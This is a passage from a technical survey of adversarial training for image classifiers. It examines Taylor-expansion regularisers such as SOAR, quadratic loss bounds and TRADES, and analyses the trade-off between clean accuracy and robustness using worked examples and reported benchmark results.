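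δ′ᵀAδ′ = δᵀHδ + 2gᵀδ + 1

so the increase predicted by the quadratic model, gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ, equals ½δ′ᵀAδ′ − ½.

The next step deals with the ℓ∞ box, over which the exact maximum is NP-hard to find. A box of half-width ε in d dimensions fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius √d · ε. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, dε² is about 3.0 and the radius about 1.74. Within this ball the squared length of δ′ is at most dε² + 1, and so

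increase ≤ ((dε² + 1)/2) · ‖A‖ − ½

where ‖A‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of A.

This bound can be very loose. In high dimensions, almost all of the ball lies outside the box. When Ma and colleagues attacked their network in both regions, the loss at the end of training reached 7.0 in the box and 20.15 in the ball. Combining slope and curvature loosens the bound further, because it ignores that the last entry of δ′ is fixed at 1. In the earlier two-pixel example, with a budget of 0.1, the best perturbation raised the quadratic model by 0.0505, and maximising slope and curvature separately gave a bound of 0.060. The augmented matrix gives a bound of 4.55, because all of δ′, with length 1.005, can go in the most curved direction. The effect is milder at the CIFAR-10 budget, where the appended 1 only lengthens the vector from 1.74 to 2.01.

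Computing ‖A‖ would require the full Hessian, so SOAR replaces it with the average length ‖Az‖ over random normal vectors z. To justify this, Ma and colleagues correctly note that the largest absolute eigenvalue is at most the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They then equate the Frobenius norm with the average of ‖Az‖. But the squared Frobenius norm equals the average of ‖Az‖², and the average of ‖Az‖ can be smaller than the Frobenius norm.

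The published bound can therefore fail. For example, if the gradient g has length 1.74 and equal entries, and H = ggᵀ, the quadratic model rises by 7.59 at a corner of the box, but the bound is only 5.96. Multiplying the average by √(π/2), or about 1.25, would repair the proof. The error probably matters little in training because the other steps are so loose.

SOAR computes Az without the Hessian by using the difference between the gradients at two points 0.01 apart. One random vector per image is enough, since averaging over 100 changed the regularised loss by no more than 0.01.

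The last component of SOAR is the choice of where to take the derivatives. When they were all taken at the clean image, the network scored 91.73% on clean images and 89.24% under PGD, but only 2.86% on adversarial examples made for a different network. Those transferred examples should be weaker than direct attacks, so this is clear evidence of masking. SOAR avoids most of this masking by starting from x′, the point that its half-budget attack reaches. With this change, accuracy was 56.06% under PGD and 79.25% on transferred examples, so the direct attack was stronger, as expected.

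The change also makes the objective ℓ(x′) plus the penalty, so it no longer contains the clean loss ℓ(x), which the expansion was supposed to isolate.

### How robust is SOAR?

The table compares ResNet-10 networks on CIFAR-10. The last two columns use targeted APGD-DLR, the attack in AutoAttack that aims at nine wrong classes in turn. Here the slope penalty also starts from a one-step attack.

| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD, 8/255 | APGD-DLR, 8/255 | APGD-DLR, 4/255 |
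|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 80.64% | 42.86% | 38.99% | 60.11% |
| Slope penalty | 65.84% | 32.28% | 27.56% | 46.91% |
| SOAR | 87.95% | 56.06% | 18.25% | 52.64% |

SOAR looks like the best method by far under one attack, but under another it is less robust at 8/255 than the plain slope penalty. It is still much more accurate on clean images at that setting.

Ma and colleagues offer three explanations. SOAR may have overfitted to attacks that use cross-entropy, which APGD-DLR does not use. It may rely partly on gradient masking, or the second-order approximation may still be too inaccurate at the full budget, so that the network is robust only to perturbations smaller than those it was trained for.

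The results at 4/255 fit the third explanation, since SOAR comes much closer to adversarial training there. But the first two probably account for more of the drop at 8/255. When the same kind of attack used cross-entropy at that budget, SOAR kept 53.40% accuracy, so most of the drop comes from changing the attack's loss. Cross-entropy gradients are least useful to an attacker when the model is very confident, and SOAR's network gave its top class an average probability of 97.71% on clean test images, compared with 70.33% for the adversarially trained network.

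Ma and colleagues reply that masking can't fully explain SOAR's robustness, because a defence that only masks its gradients should fall to 0% under attacks that don't use them. SOAR kept 68.57% under one such attack and 35.94% under AutoAttack's random search. The reply is right that some of the robustness is real, since SOAR also kept 18.25% under APGD-DLR. But surviving a weaker attack doesn't show that an image would survive a stronger one. SOAR did worse under an ℓ2 budget of 1.74, the radius of the ball in its derivation. It scored 56.89% under 100-step PGD and 0.97% under APGD-DLR, compared with 22.00% for adversarial training.

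SOAR was also difficult to train. It needed a normally trained network as a starting point, a cap on the penalty's gradient and a carefully chosen learning rate to avoid a late collapse. It brought no meaningful gain in networks with batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales activations. Ma and colleagues removed those layers. They did not test SOAR's robustness on a WideResNet because very deep networks are hard to train without batch normalisation.

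### A bound that holds at any budget

The expansions so far treat the loss as a function of the pixels, so they have to approximate the whole network. The expansion by You and Lee treats it as a function of the class scores instead, so it only has to approximate the cross-entropy, which is smooth and has a simple Hessian.

Let Δ be the change in the scores when the input moves from x to x + δ. Let p be the list of class probabilities at x, and y the list with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the scores is p − y. Taylor's theorem then gives an exact equation:

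ℓ(x + δ) = ℓ(x) + (p − y)ᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀCΔ

Here C is the Hessian with respect to the scores, evaluated at some point between the old scores and the new ones. If q is the vector of probabilities at that point, then C = diag(q) − qqᵀ.

It remains to bound the last term. For any symmetric matrix, ΔᵀCΔ is at most the largest eigenvalue times ‖Δ‖², and no eigenvalue can exceed the largest row sum of absolute values. Row j of C has the diagonal entry qⱼ(1 − qⱼ), and its other entries have absolute values that add up to qⱼ(1 − qⱼ) as well. The row sum is therefore 2qⱼ(1 − qⱼ), which is never more than ½. This gives the quadratic upper bound:

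ℓ(x + δ) ≤ ℓ(x) + (p − y)ᵀΔ + ¼‖Δ‖²

You and Lee use the convexity of cross-entropy to identify the largest eigenvalue with the norm of C. The upper bound would hold without that step, since an eigenvalue never exceeds the norm. Convexity is more useful for a lower bound, because it ensures that ΔᵀCΔ can't be negative. The attacked loss therefore always lies between the first two terms and the full bound.

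This does not require a small budget or a smooth network, because kinks only affect Δ, which two forward passes compute exactly. The table uses the earlier linear model, whose weights grow by some factor while its answers stay the same, and assumes that the attack changes the two class scores by equal and opposite amounts.

| Factor | Second-order expansion in pixels | True worst-case loss | Bound in scores |
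|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.794 | 0.798 | 0.801 |
| 5 | 0.600 | 1.313 | 2.238 |
| 10 | 0.101 | 2.127 | 8.022 |
| 20 | 0.0009 | 4.018 | 32.000 |

Larger weights made the pixel expansion vanish, but they make this bound grow rapidly, so training can't reduce it just by making the model more confident. However, the bound overestimates the loss of confident models, by a factor of eight in the last row.

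An attack still has to supply δ. The inequality bounds the loss at the point the attack finds, but if the attack is weak, the true worst-case loss can exceed that bound. For this reason, You and Lee keep existing attacks and change only the training loss.

### Training on the bound

You and Lee tried two versions. The static version uses the bound throughout training. The decreasing version starts with the bound and moves linearly to ordinary adversarial loss, so the bound's share falls from nearly 1 in the first epoch to 0 in the last. They reason that a pessimistic loss helps while the model is fragile, but later overcorrects and lowers clean accuracy.

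The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. FGSM-RS is a single-step attack from a random starting point.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.53% | 48.33% | 2.34 |
| PGD, static bound | 80.24% | 49.91% | 2.64 |
| PGD, decreasing bound | 82.78% | 49.02% | 2.64 |
| FGSM-RS | 84.32% | 43.34% | 0.86 |
| FGSM-RS, static bound | 71.13% | 38.48% | 1.16 |
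| FGSM-RS, decreasing bound | 72.90% | 39.31% | 1.16 |

With PGD, the static bound lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 1.6, while the decreasing bound improved both slightly. A larger network, WideResNet-34-10, showed the same pattern. But the decreasing bound does not always improve both accuracies. On CIFAR-100, it lowered that network's clean accuracy from 58.56% to 52.98% and raised its robust accuracy only from 25.70% to 27.20%.

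With FGSM-RS, the bound seriously hurt results on ResNet-18. You and Lee suggest that the attack often finds misleading examples, and that the bound then smooths the loss around the wrong points. This is plausible, but the results are inconsistent. On WideResNet-34-10, the static bound raised FGSM-RS's AutoAttack accuracy from 45.18% to 46.65%, while the decreasing bound lowered it to 36.78%.

Most other single-step methods gained up to about four points of robustness. N-FGSM's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 45.17% to 47.00% in one experiment and from 48.98% to 51.32% in another with nominally the same settings. The gains were similar, but the starting accuracies differed by almost four points, so a one-point difference between two methods in these tables may mean little.

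The bound is valid at any budget, but it becomes less useful as the budget grows. With PGD, the static bound's gain in robust accuracy shrank from 2.1 points at 4/255 to 0.7 points at 16/255. Larger perturbations change the scores more, which widens the gap between the bound and the attacked loss.

Its last term penalises how much the model's outputs change under attack, much as the TRADES method does. In the same experiments, TRADES reached 82.11% clean accuracy and 50.16% under AutoAttack, better than the static bound on both, but it took 3.50 hours.

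### Mixup and noisy weights

Mixup uses no attack, but an expansion links it to adversarial training. It blends two examples and their labels in the same proportion. Zhang and colleagues show that this is equivalent to keeping the original label and moving the input part of the way towards another, randomly chosen example, with the size of the move drawn from a slightly different distribution.

Suppose the data are centred, so that the partner is zero on average. Moving an input a share a of the way towards its partner then shrinks the input by that share, on average. For a linear two-class model, this cuts the margin of a correctly classified example by the same share. An ℓ2 attack of length a‖x‖ · |cos(w, x)| would reduce the margin by the same amount. If the blending proportions are uniform, a averages one third, so an example with margin 1 and ‖w‖ = 1 loses a third of its margin on average,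 as it would under an attack of size one third.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the second-order approximation of the mixup loss is at least as large as that of the adversarial loss, for a budget set by the example with the smallest cosine with w. The result also covers ReLU networks with two classes, using the score's input gradient in place of w. The budget can be small. In a test on 100 random points, the smallest cosine for a ReLU network was 0.061 after training, which with uniform mixing proportions gives a budget of about 2% of the shortest input's length.

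The proof compares two approximations, and both can be far too low for confident models. Zhang and colleagues therefore claim robustness only to small attacks, typically single-step ones.

*Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2023) expands in the model's weights instead of its input. The method adds small random noise to the weights and trains the model to keep its outputs on clean and attacked images close under that noise. Sampling many noisy models would be slow, so it expands the outputs to second order around the noise-free weights and penalises the difference between clean and attacked images at each order. The zeroth-order term is almost the same as TRADES, and training still uses the ten-step attack. The paper reports higher clean and robust accuracy on several datasets.

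One step of the derivation uses Jensen's inequality to bound the loss of a sum of terms by the sum of their losses, but that inequality applies to averages. With the convex function u², for example, (1 + 1)² = 4, which is more than 1² + 1² = 2. The terms may still make a good penalty, but the derivation does not prove that they bound the original objective.

### What does replacing the attack gain and cost?

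The clearest gain is speed, but it depends on the method. Local linearity regularisation cut training time on ImageNet by a factor of five because it needed few search steps. SOAR needs only three forward and four backward passes per batch, yet an epoch with a WideResNet took 26.5 minutes, compared with 19 for adversarial training on ten-step PGD. This is probably partly because training has to differentiate the input gradients again with respect to the parameters, which is slower than an ordinary pass. Comparing methods by their number of attack steps can therefore overstate the time saved.

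Removing the attack completely makes models much less robust, at least in ReLU networks. With the slope penalty, starting from a one-step attack instead of the clean image raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 23.65% to 32.28%, although clean accuracy fell by almost the same amount, from 74.43% to 65.84%.

The more reliable methods use the expansion to make a short search or an existing attack more effective. Local linearity regularisation compares the linear approximation with the actual loss at a point away from x, and the quadratic upper bound uses the actual change in the scores. Both would detect a steep rise that the derivatives at x don't reflect, if the search reaches it. They also keep the clean loss as a separate term at full weight, unlike SOAR.

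## Does separating the terms separate accuracy from robustness?

Zhu and colleagues claim that in their training objective the clean loss affects only accuracy on clean inputs, and the perturbation term affects only robustness. If so, raising the weight on the perturbation term would never reduce clean accuracy. But both terms depend on the same parameters, so a change that lowers one will usually change the other too.

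### One parameter, two risks

A model with a single parameter is enough to test the claim. Let the input x be a standard normal variable and the target y = x + noise, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The model predicts θx, and an attacker can move x by up to ε = 0.5. The model's error then has variance s² = (1 − θ)² + 0.25, which is also its clean risk, meaning its average clean loss. Averaging the earlier formula for squared error over the data gives

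adversarial risk = s² + 2ε|θ|s√(2/π) + ε²θ²

because a normal variable with standard deviation s has an average absolute value of s√(2/π). Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, derived this formula for any number of parameters. As before, the three terms are the clean, slope and curvature terms, and they are exact.

| θ | Clean risk | Slope term | Curvature term | Adversarial risk |
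|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.250 | 0 | 0 | 1.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.282 | 0.063 | 0.845 |
| 0.73 | 0.323 | 0.331 | 0.133 | 0.787 |
| 0.9 | 0.260 | 0.366 | 0.203 | 0.829 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.399 | 0.250 | 0.899 |

Clean risk is lowest at θ = 1, and adversarial risk is lowest near θ = 0.73. At θ = 1 the clean risk has zero slope, but the two perturbation terms are still increasing with θ. Any positive weight on them therefore affects accuracy, because it moves the optimal θ below 1 and raises the clean risk.

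The clean term also affects robustness. If θ starts at 0, training on the clean loss alone first lowers the adversarial risk from 1.250 to 0.787 at θ = 0.73, then raises it to 0.899 at θ = 1. Between θ = 0.73 and θ = 1, the gradients of the clean and adversarial risks point in opposite directions.

Training on the perturbation terms alone would be worse still. They vanish at θ = 0, where the model predicts zero for every input. An attack cannot change that prediction, but the adversarial risk is 1.250, well above its value at θ = 1. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) likewise notes that a classifier that always predicts the same class is perfectly consistent but can be no better than guessing. Robust error is never lower than clean error, as *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), the paper that introduced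 TRADES, notes.

The experiments of Zhu and colleagues also contradict their claim. Clean accuracy falls as the steps get longer, even though the clean loss has weight 1 in their split whatever the step size. If the other term affected only robustness, clean accuracy would not change. On SST-2, BERT reached 92.32% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 88.99% with their version of PGD.

A milder version of the claim is true. For a fixed model, the two terms measure different things, and weighting them separately gives some control over the balance between accuracy and robustness. Near the clean optimum, adversarial risk falls much faster than clean risk rises. For example, moving θ from 1 to 0.9 lowers the adversarial risk by 0.070 and raises the clean risk by 0.010.

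### Two sets of weights

Wei, Zhao and Li (2023), in *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters*, make a similar argument for neural networks. They compare one training update on the clean loss with one that also includes the slope term. The two updates start from the same network weights but produce different ones, and the expected difference grows with the budget and the weight given to adversarial loss. They also found that, in trained networks, the average weights of the convolutional filters cluster more tightly after robust training than after ordinary training.

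Wei and colleagues conclude that a network with fixed weights can hardly do well on both clean and attacked inputs. Their derivation doesn't establish this. It shows that the two updates differ, but doesn't rule out a single set of weights that serves both purposes. They propose a network that adjusts its weights according to whether a second component, a detector, classifies the input as attacked. In the regression example, a perfect detector would allow θ = 1 on clean inputs and θ = 0.73 on attacked ones, giving risks of 0.250 and 0.787. However, an attacker can try to fool the detector too. Wei and colleagues mention MagNet, an earlier defence with a separate detector, which failed against an attack adapted to it.

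### When the data force a choice

For some data, no model can have both low clean error and low robust error, though the coupling alone doesn't show this. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a two-class problem with labels +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time, and d weak features, which are normally distributed with mean η times the label and variance 1. With η = 3/√d, averaging the weak features gives the right answer more than 99% of the time. For 3,072 weak features, η is 0.054, so an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, or 0.108, can make the weak features look like those of the other class, while the strong feature hardly changes.

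An attacked input from class −1 whose strong feature is correct has a strong feature of about −1 and weak features typical of class +1. A clean input from class +1 with a wrong strong feature looks the same, so a classifier that is right about one is wrong about the other. Attacked inputs of this kind make up 95% of their class, and such clean inputs make up 5% of theirs, so each percentage point of clean error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. Relying on the strong feature alone gives 95% clean and robust accuracy. More training data can't raise these limits, because they come from the distribution.

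One objection is that the attack in this example changes the right answer. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the perturbed inputs are not proper adversarial examples under its definition. A quick calculation supports the objection. In a typical attacked input, the strong feature favours the original class by 19 to 1, but the weak features favour the other class by about 66 million (e¹⁸) to 1, so someone who knew the distribution perfectly would also pick the other class.

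Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, add that attacks on images are supposed to be imperceptible. People classify the original and altered pictures alike, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust already exists. Tsipras and colleagues anticipated this reply, noting that people are less accurate than machine-learning models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use fragile features that people ignore. If so, a robust model has to give up the accuracy those features provide. The size of that loss on real images has to be measured, since it can't be inferred from the constructed example.

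### How much depends on noise?

For linear regression, Javanmard and colleagues computed the whole Pareto front, the set of models for which neither risk can fall without the other rising. They assume normally distributed inputs and an ℓ2 budget. Every model on the front is the true coefficient vector shrunk towards zero, and in the one-parameter example the front runs from θ = 1 to θ = 0.73. No training method can do better than the front, even with unlimited data and computing power. Given enough data, ordinary adversarial training can reach every point on it by varying the ℓ2 budget used in training.

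But the conflict in the one-parameter example comes from the noise. Without noise, θ = 1 gives a clean risk of zero and the lowest possible adversarial risk, 0.25. Shrinking θ would weaken the attack but create errors for it to enlarge, and for any budget below about 0.80, those errors would raise the adversarial risk more than the weaker attack would lower it. With a noise level of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the best θ under attack is about 0.93, and using it instead of θ = 1 raises the clean risk only from 0.010 to 0.015.

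Labels in standard image datasets are fairly clean, so regression with noisy targets probably exaggerates the conflict between accuracy and robustness in image classification. The loss also differs, because squared error counts every shift in the output, while a classifier's predicted label stays the same until the shift exceeds its margin.

### Correct extra data can hurt

Raghunathan and colleagues removed the noise and still found a trade-off. In their setting, the true model has no error on clean or attacked inputs, and every perturbed training example has the correct label. But there are too few examples to determine all the coefficients, so training chooses the shortest coefficient vector that fits the data.

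Suppose the true coefficients are (1, 0, 1) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with target 1. The fit with the smallest norm is (0, 0, 1). Adding the input (1, 1, 0), whose correct target is also 1, changes this fit to (0.5, 0.5, 1). The error in the first coefficient halves, but the second coefficient, which was right, is now wrong by 0.5. If the input coordinates are independent with mean zero, and the first two have variances of 1 and 10, the average squared error on new inputs rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75. A third linearly independent input, with its correct target, would determine all three coefficients and remove the error.

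This explanation implies that the loss of clean accuracy should shrink as the training set grows, and Raghunathan and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-10. In experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, however, adversarial training on very few images sometimes improved clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and became harmful as they added data. The theory of Javanmard and colleagues shows the same pattern for linear regression. Moderate adversarial training lowers clean risk when there are fewer examples than parameters, but with ten examples per parameter it barely helps at first and then hurts.

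Concurrent work by Min and others, which Raghunathan and colleagues discuss, suggests that both patterns can be parts of one curve. As data increases, the gap in clean error first widens and then closes if perturbations are small, but it never closes if they are large enough to change the right answer. This explanation fits the evidence, though Min and others checked it only in simulations.

If scarce data are the cause, unlabelled data should help. Robust self-training first trains an ordinary model, uses it to label extra images, and then trains a robust model on all the images. For noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the robust model's clean error is no higher than the ordinary model's, and that attacks don't increase its error. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images, under a 20-step gradient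 attack at 8/255.

| Training | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD, with robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with robust self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |

With half a million extra unlabelled images, both robust methods improve on both clean accuracy and robustness, which would be impossible if they had already been on a fixed Pareto front. But their clean accuracy should be compared with that of the ordinary model that used the same images. PGD with self-training is still 4.6 points behind that model, so the extra images reduced the trade-off but did not eliminate it.

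### Are the classes far enough apart?

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem in which the classes overlap. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether classes of real images overlap in the same way. For each image, they found the closest training image with a different label, measuring distance in the ℓ∞ norm with pixel values from 0 to 1.

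| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training images | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The figures leave out a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images. All the distances are more than twice the budget. If different classes are always at least 2r apart, an attack of size r leaves an image within r of its own class and at least r from every other. A classifier that picks the nearest class is therefore perfectly accurate and perfectly robust up to that size. Its scores also change slowly, since an image's distance to any class changes by no more than the distance the image moves. For CIFAR-10, r would be about 0.106, more than three times the usual budget.

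The weak point is the step from a sample to the whole distribution. A set of 50,000 images of random noise, each with 3,072 values and a random label, would pass the test easily, because even the closest two would differ by about 0.9 in some value. Yet no classifier could predict the label of a new image. Large distances in a sample are therefore weak evidence that a learnable robust classifier exists. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy on the distribution, but argue that close pairs with different labels must at least be rare, since none appeared in the test sets. That is a reasonable argument that a good classifier exists, but the classifier in the proof needs to know every possible image of each class.

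Their measurements of trained networks are more informative. A network trained with PGD correctly classified 99.84% of clean CIFAR-10 training images and about 93% of them under a ten-step attack. On test images, its accuracy was 83.51% clean and 43.51% under attack. Contrary to the view of Wei and colleagues, one set of weights can therefore fit both clean and attacked versions of the images it was trained on. The two goals conflict even on the training data in the one-parameter example, but in large networks most of the loss appears on new images.

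Better generalisation should then reduce the conflict. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random units during training. On CIFAR-10, it raised a TRADES network's robust accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32% and its clean accuracy from 84.46% to 84.69%, though clean accuracy was still about nine points below that of ordinary training. On SVHN, a robust self-training network with dropout reached 95.19% clean accuracy, compared with 96.66% for ordinary training, but its accuracy under attack was only 55.22%.

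### Should the right answer move with the input?

All these arguments assume that the correct output stays the same when the input changes. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, think this assumption causes much of the trade-off. Suppose the true probability of a class is 80% at x and 60% at a nearby point x′. The usual robust error measures how far the model's output at x′ is from the true probability at x. A model that gives the true probabilities everywhere therefore has an error of about 0.09 at x′, measured by KL divergence, the standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. To reduce that error, the model has to vary its output less around x, which makes it less accurate.

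Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares the model with the truth at the same point x′. The true probabilities then have zero error, so accuracy and robustness agree by definition. The same change removes the conflict from the one-parameter example. If the target becomes x + δ + noise when the attacker moves the input by δ, the noise is the only error left for the model with θ = 1, and both risks are 0.25.

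Which definition is right depends on what the attacker does. If x is a temperature reading, the right prediction changes when the attacker heats the room, but not when the attacker tampers with the thermometer. Attacks on images are nearly always like tampering with the thermometer, because an imperceptibly altered picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog. The new definition is better suited to ambiguous pictures, for which the true probabilities may change within the perturbation budget.

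It also changes training less than one might expect, because nobody knows the true probabilities at perturbed points. Pang and colleagues show that after replacing KL divergence with a true distance, the new error differs from the usual one by at most a constant C, which measures how much the true probabilities vary within the perturbation budget. Training can therefore minimise the usual error instead. In practice, they mainly replace KL divergence with squared error and keep the labels fixed as before.

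The constant C is useful as a warning threshold. If training pushes the usual error below C, the model has become smoother than the truth, and the new error has to rise. In a toy problem where C was about 0.12, the new error began to rise when the usual error reached that value. The paper's models, trained with a million generated images, ranked near the top of RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, in 2022.

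### Straighter scores instead of constant ones

Two later papers that share a first author also attribute the problem to the demand for constant outputs, but they keep the labels fixed and change the training objective. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, compared how far successful and failed attacks move a network's class scores. Successful attacks move the scores further than failed ones in an ordinary network, but less far in a network trained with PGD on CIFAR-10. Wang and Liu infer that the adversarially trained network has learned the images on which attacks succeed too thoroughly, so that it ignores the perturbation and misplaces the decision boundary.

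Differences in margin may offer a simpler explanation. An attack succeeds when it moves the scores by more than the margin, so a move of 1 is enough for an image with a margin of 0.5, while a move of 2 is not enough for an image with a margin of 5. Images with small margins may also have small scores that move little, without anything being over-learned. Comparing images with similar margins would help separate the two explanations.

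Their remedy, robust perception, asks the scores to change in proportion to the perturbation. Let z(x) be the scores, x′ the attacked input and Δ = x′ − x. The method takes a point x̃ at a fraction a of the way from x to x′, by default halfway, and adds a penalty to the usual adversarial loss:

‖ (z(x̃) − z(x))/a − (z(x′) − z(x̃))/(1 − a) ‖²

If we expand each score to second order, the slope is the same in both fractions and cancels. The remaining difference for each class is −½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is here the Hessian of that class's score, and it doesn't depend on a. The penalty is therefore the sum over classes of the squared second-order term. Wang and Liu similarly prove that their objective drives ΔᵀHΔ to zero. Their definition constrains only the lengths of the score changes, which a spiral path could also meet, but the penalty compares the changes themselves and so requires a straight path.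 Like CURE, the method reduces curvature, but it penalises the curvature of the scores rather than that of the cross-entropy. It doesn't limit the slope, so robustness still has to come from the adversarial loss.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, provide better evidence that the objective itself is partly at fault. They selected the CIFAR-10 training images on which an attack of just 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual budget, could fool the network. Reducing the training perturbation on these images to 0.8/255 or to zero hardly affected the network's robustness, and a suitably small perturbation improved its clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbation on all the other images severely damaged robustness. So full-strength attacks on images near the boundary seem to reduce clean accuracy while adding almost no robustness. The experiment used one small network and one dataset,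 but it tested the cause directly by changing the training perturbations.

Their method uses weaker perturbations on those images and adds a second penalty. For this penalty, the method attacks two randomly altered copies of an image, blends the results, and penalizes the difference between the prediction on the blend and the same blend of the predictions on the unattacked copies. They describe this as controlling derivatives of every order, but the sum in their theorem starts at the second derivative, so it again leaves out the slope.

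The table compares both methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. ReBAT is a strong existing method that averages the network's weights during training, and CutMix pastes part of one training image into another.

| Network | Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| ResNet-18 | PGD + robust perception | 83.20% | 48.00% |
| ResNet-18 | Robust alignment | 83.69% | 47.94% |
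| PreActResNet-18 | ReBAT | 82.09% | 50.72% |
| PreActResNet-18 | ReBAT + robust perception | 82.63% | 51.00% |
| PreActResNet-18 | ReBAT + robust alignment | 82.76% | 51.65% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | ReBAT + CutMix | 86.66% | 55.64% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | ReBAT + CutMix + robust perception | 87.57% | 55.79% |

Clean and robust accuracy both improve in every comparison here, but by no more than about 1.3 points. The improvement also depends on the starting method. When robust perception was added to MART, which gives extra weight to misclassified images, clean accuracy fell from 77.93% to 75.44% and AutoAttack accuracy rose by only 0.33 points. Some of the smaller differences may be chance, because Wang and colleagues list robust perception on PreActResNet-18 at 82.27% clean and 50.75% robust accuracy, slightly below Wang and Liu's published figures.

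These results are for small and medium-sized networks trained without extra data, so they are not overall records for CIFAR-10. An ordinarily trained ResNet-18 reaches about 94.6% accuracy on clean images, as You and Lee reported. Straightening the scores therefore recovers less than a tenth of the clean accuracy that the same network loses through adversarial training.

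## What does a fixed weight do, and how is it chosen?

The simplest way to balance accuracy and robustness is to pick one number before training and leave it alone. Yin and Ruan, in *Boosting Adversarial Training via Fisher-Rao Norm-based Regularization*, write the usual objective as

(1 − λ) × clean loss + λ × adversarial loss

With λ = 0 this is ordinary training, and with λ = 1 it is adversarial training. The mixture equals ℓ(x) + λR, where R is again the gap between the two losses. For an ℓ∞ budget, the expansion turns it into

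ℓ(x) + λε‖g‖₁ + (λε²/2) · sign(g)ᵀH sign(g) + terms of order λε³

Raising λ therefore adds weight to the slope and the curvature without taking any from the clean loss.

### A smaller weight or a smaller budget?

The slope term depends on λ and ε only through their product λε, so to first order, mixing in clean loss has the same effect as reducing the attack budget. For example, adversarial loss at half weight and a budget of 8/255 gives the same first-order objective as adversarial loss at full weight and a budget of 4/255.

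The mixture differs from a budget of λε in the curvature term. The mixture multiplies the curvature by λε²/2, while the budget of λε multiplies it by (λε)²/2, which is only λ times as large. The earlier logistic example, with margin 1 and ‖w‖ = 1, shows the size of the difference.

| Objective | Clean loss + slope | Clean loss + slope + curvature | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half weight, budget 1 | 0.4477 | 0.4969 | 0.5032 |
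| Full weight, budget 0.5 | 0.4477 | 0.4723 | 0.4741 |

The gap is modest here, but it can be much larger on confident examples. In the margin-6 example, half weight at a budget of 0.8 gives 1.065, while full weight at a budget of 0.4 gives 0.127, because the larger attack pushes the example across the decision boundary and the smaller one doesn't. Reducing the budget removes most of the contribution from examples that are safe at the smaller budget, whereas reducing the weight only scales their contribution down.

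In the one-parameter regression from the discussion of accuracy and robustness, the best θ was 1 for clean inputs and about 0.73 under attack with ε = 0.5. Putting half the weight on the adversarial loss at ε = 0.5 gives θ ≈ 0.84, while putting full weight on it at ε = 0.25 gives θ ≈ 0.88. Plain adversarial training needs ε ≈ 0.33 to match the half-weight mixture. With a single parameter, changing the weight and changing ε move the model along the same trade-off between accuracy and robustness, only on different scales. Larger models can respond differently to the two changes.

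In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) treat both the weight in the loss and the training budget as ways to shift the balance between clean accuracy and robustness.

The mixture can't give R a weight above 1 without giving the clean loss a negative weight. This looks odd, even though the expansion still contains ℓ(x) at full weight. The most widely used method for balancing the two goals doesn't have this limit, because it replaces R with a different term.

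### TRADES splits the error

That method is TRADES, which *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* derived from a split of errors, not of losses. An attacked input counts as an error if the model was already wrong at x, or if it was right at x but some permitted perturbation changes its answer. These cases exclude each other, so

robust error = natural error + boundary error

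and the equation is exact at any budget. You and Lee's adversarially trained ResNet-18, with 81.53% clean accuracy and 48.33% under AutoAttack, has a natural error of 18.47% and a boundary error of 33.20%. (A stronger attack could only raise the second figure.)

Training can't minimise these errors directly, because a count of mistakes has no useful gradient. TRADES substitutes cross-entropy for the natural error. For the boundary error it uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions at x and at x + δ:

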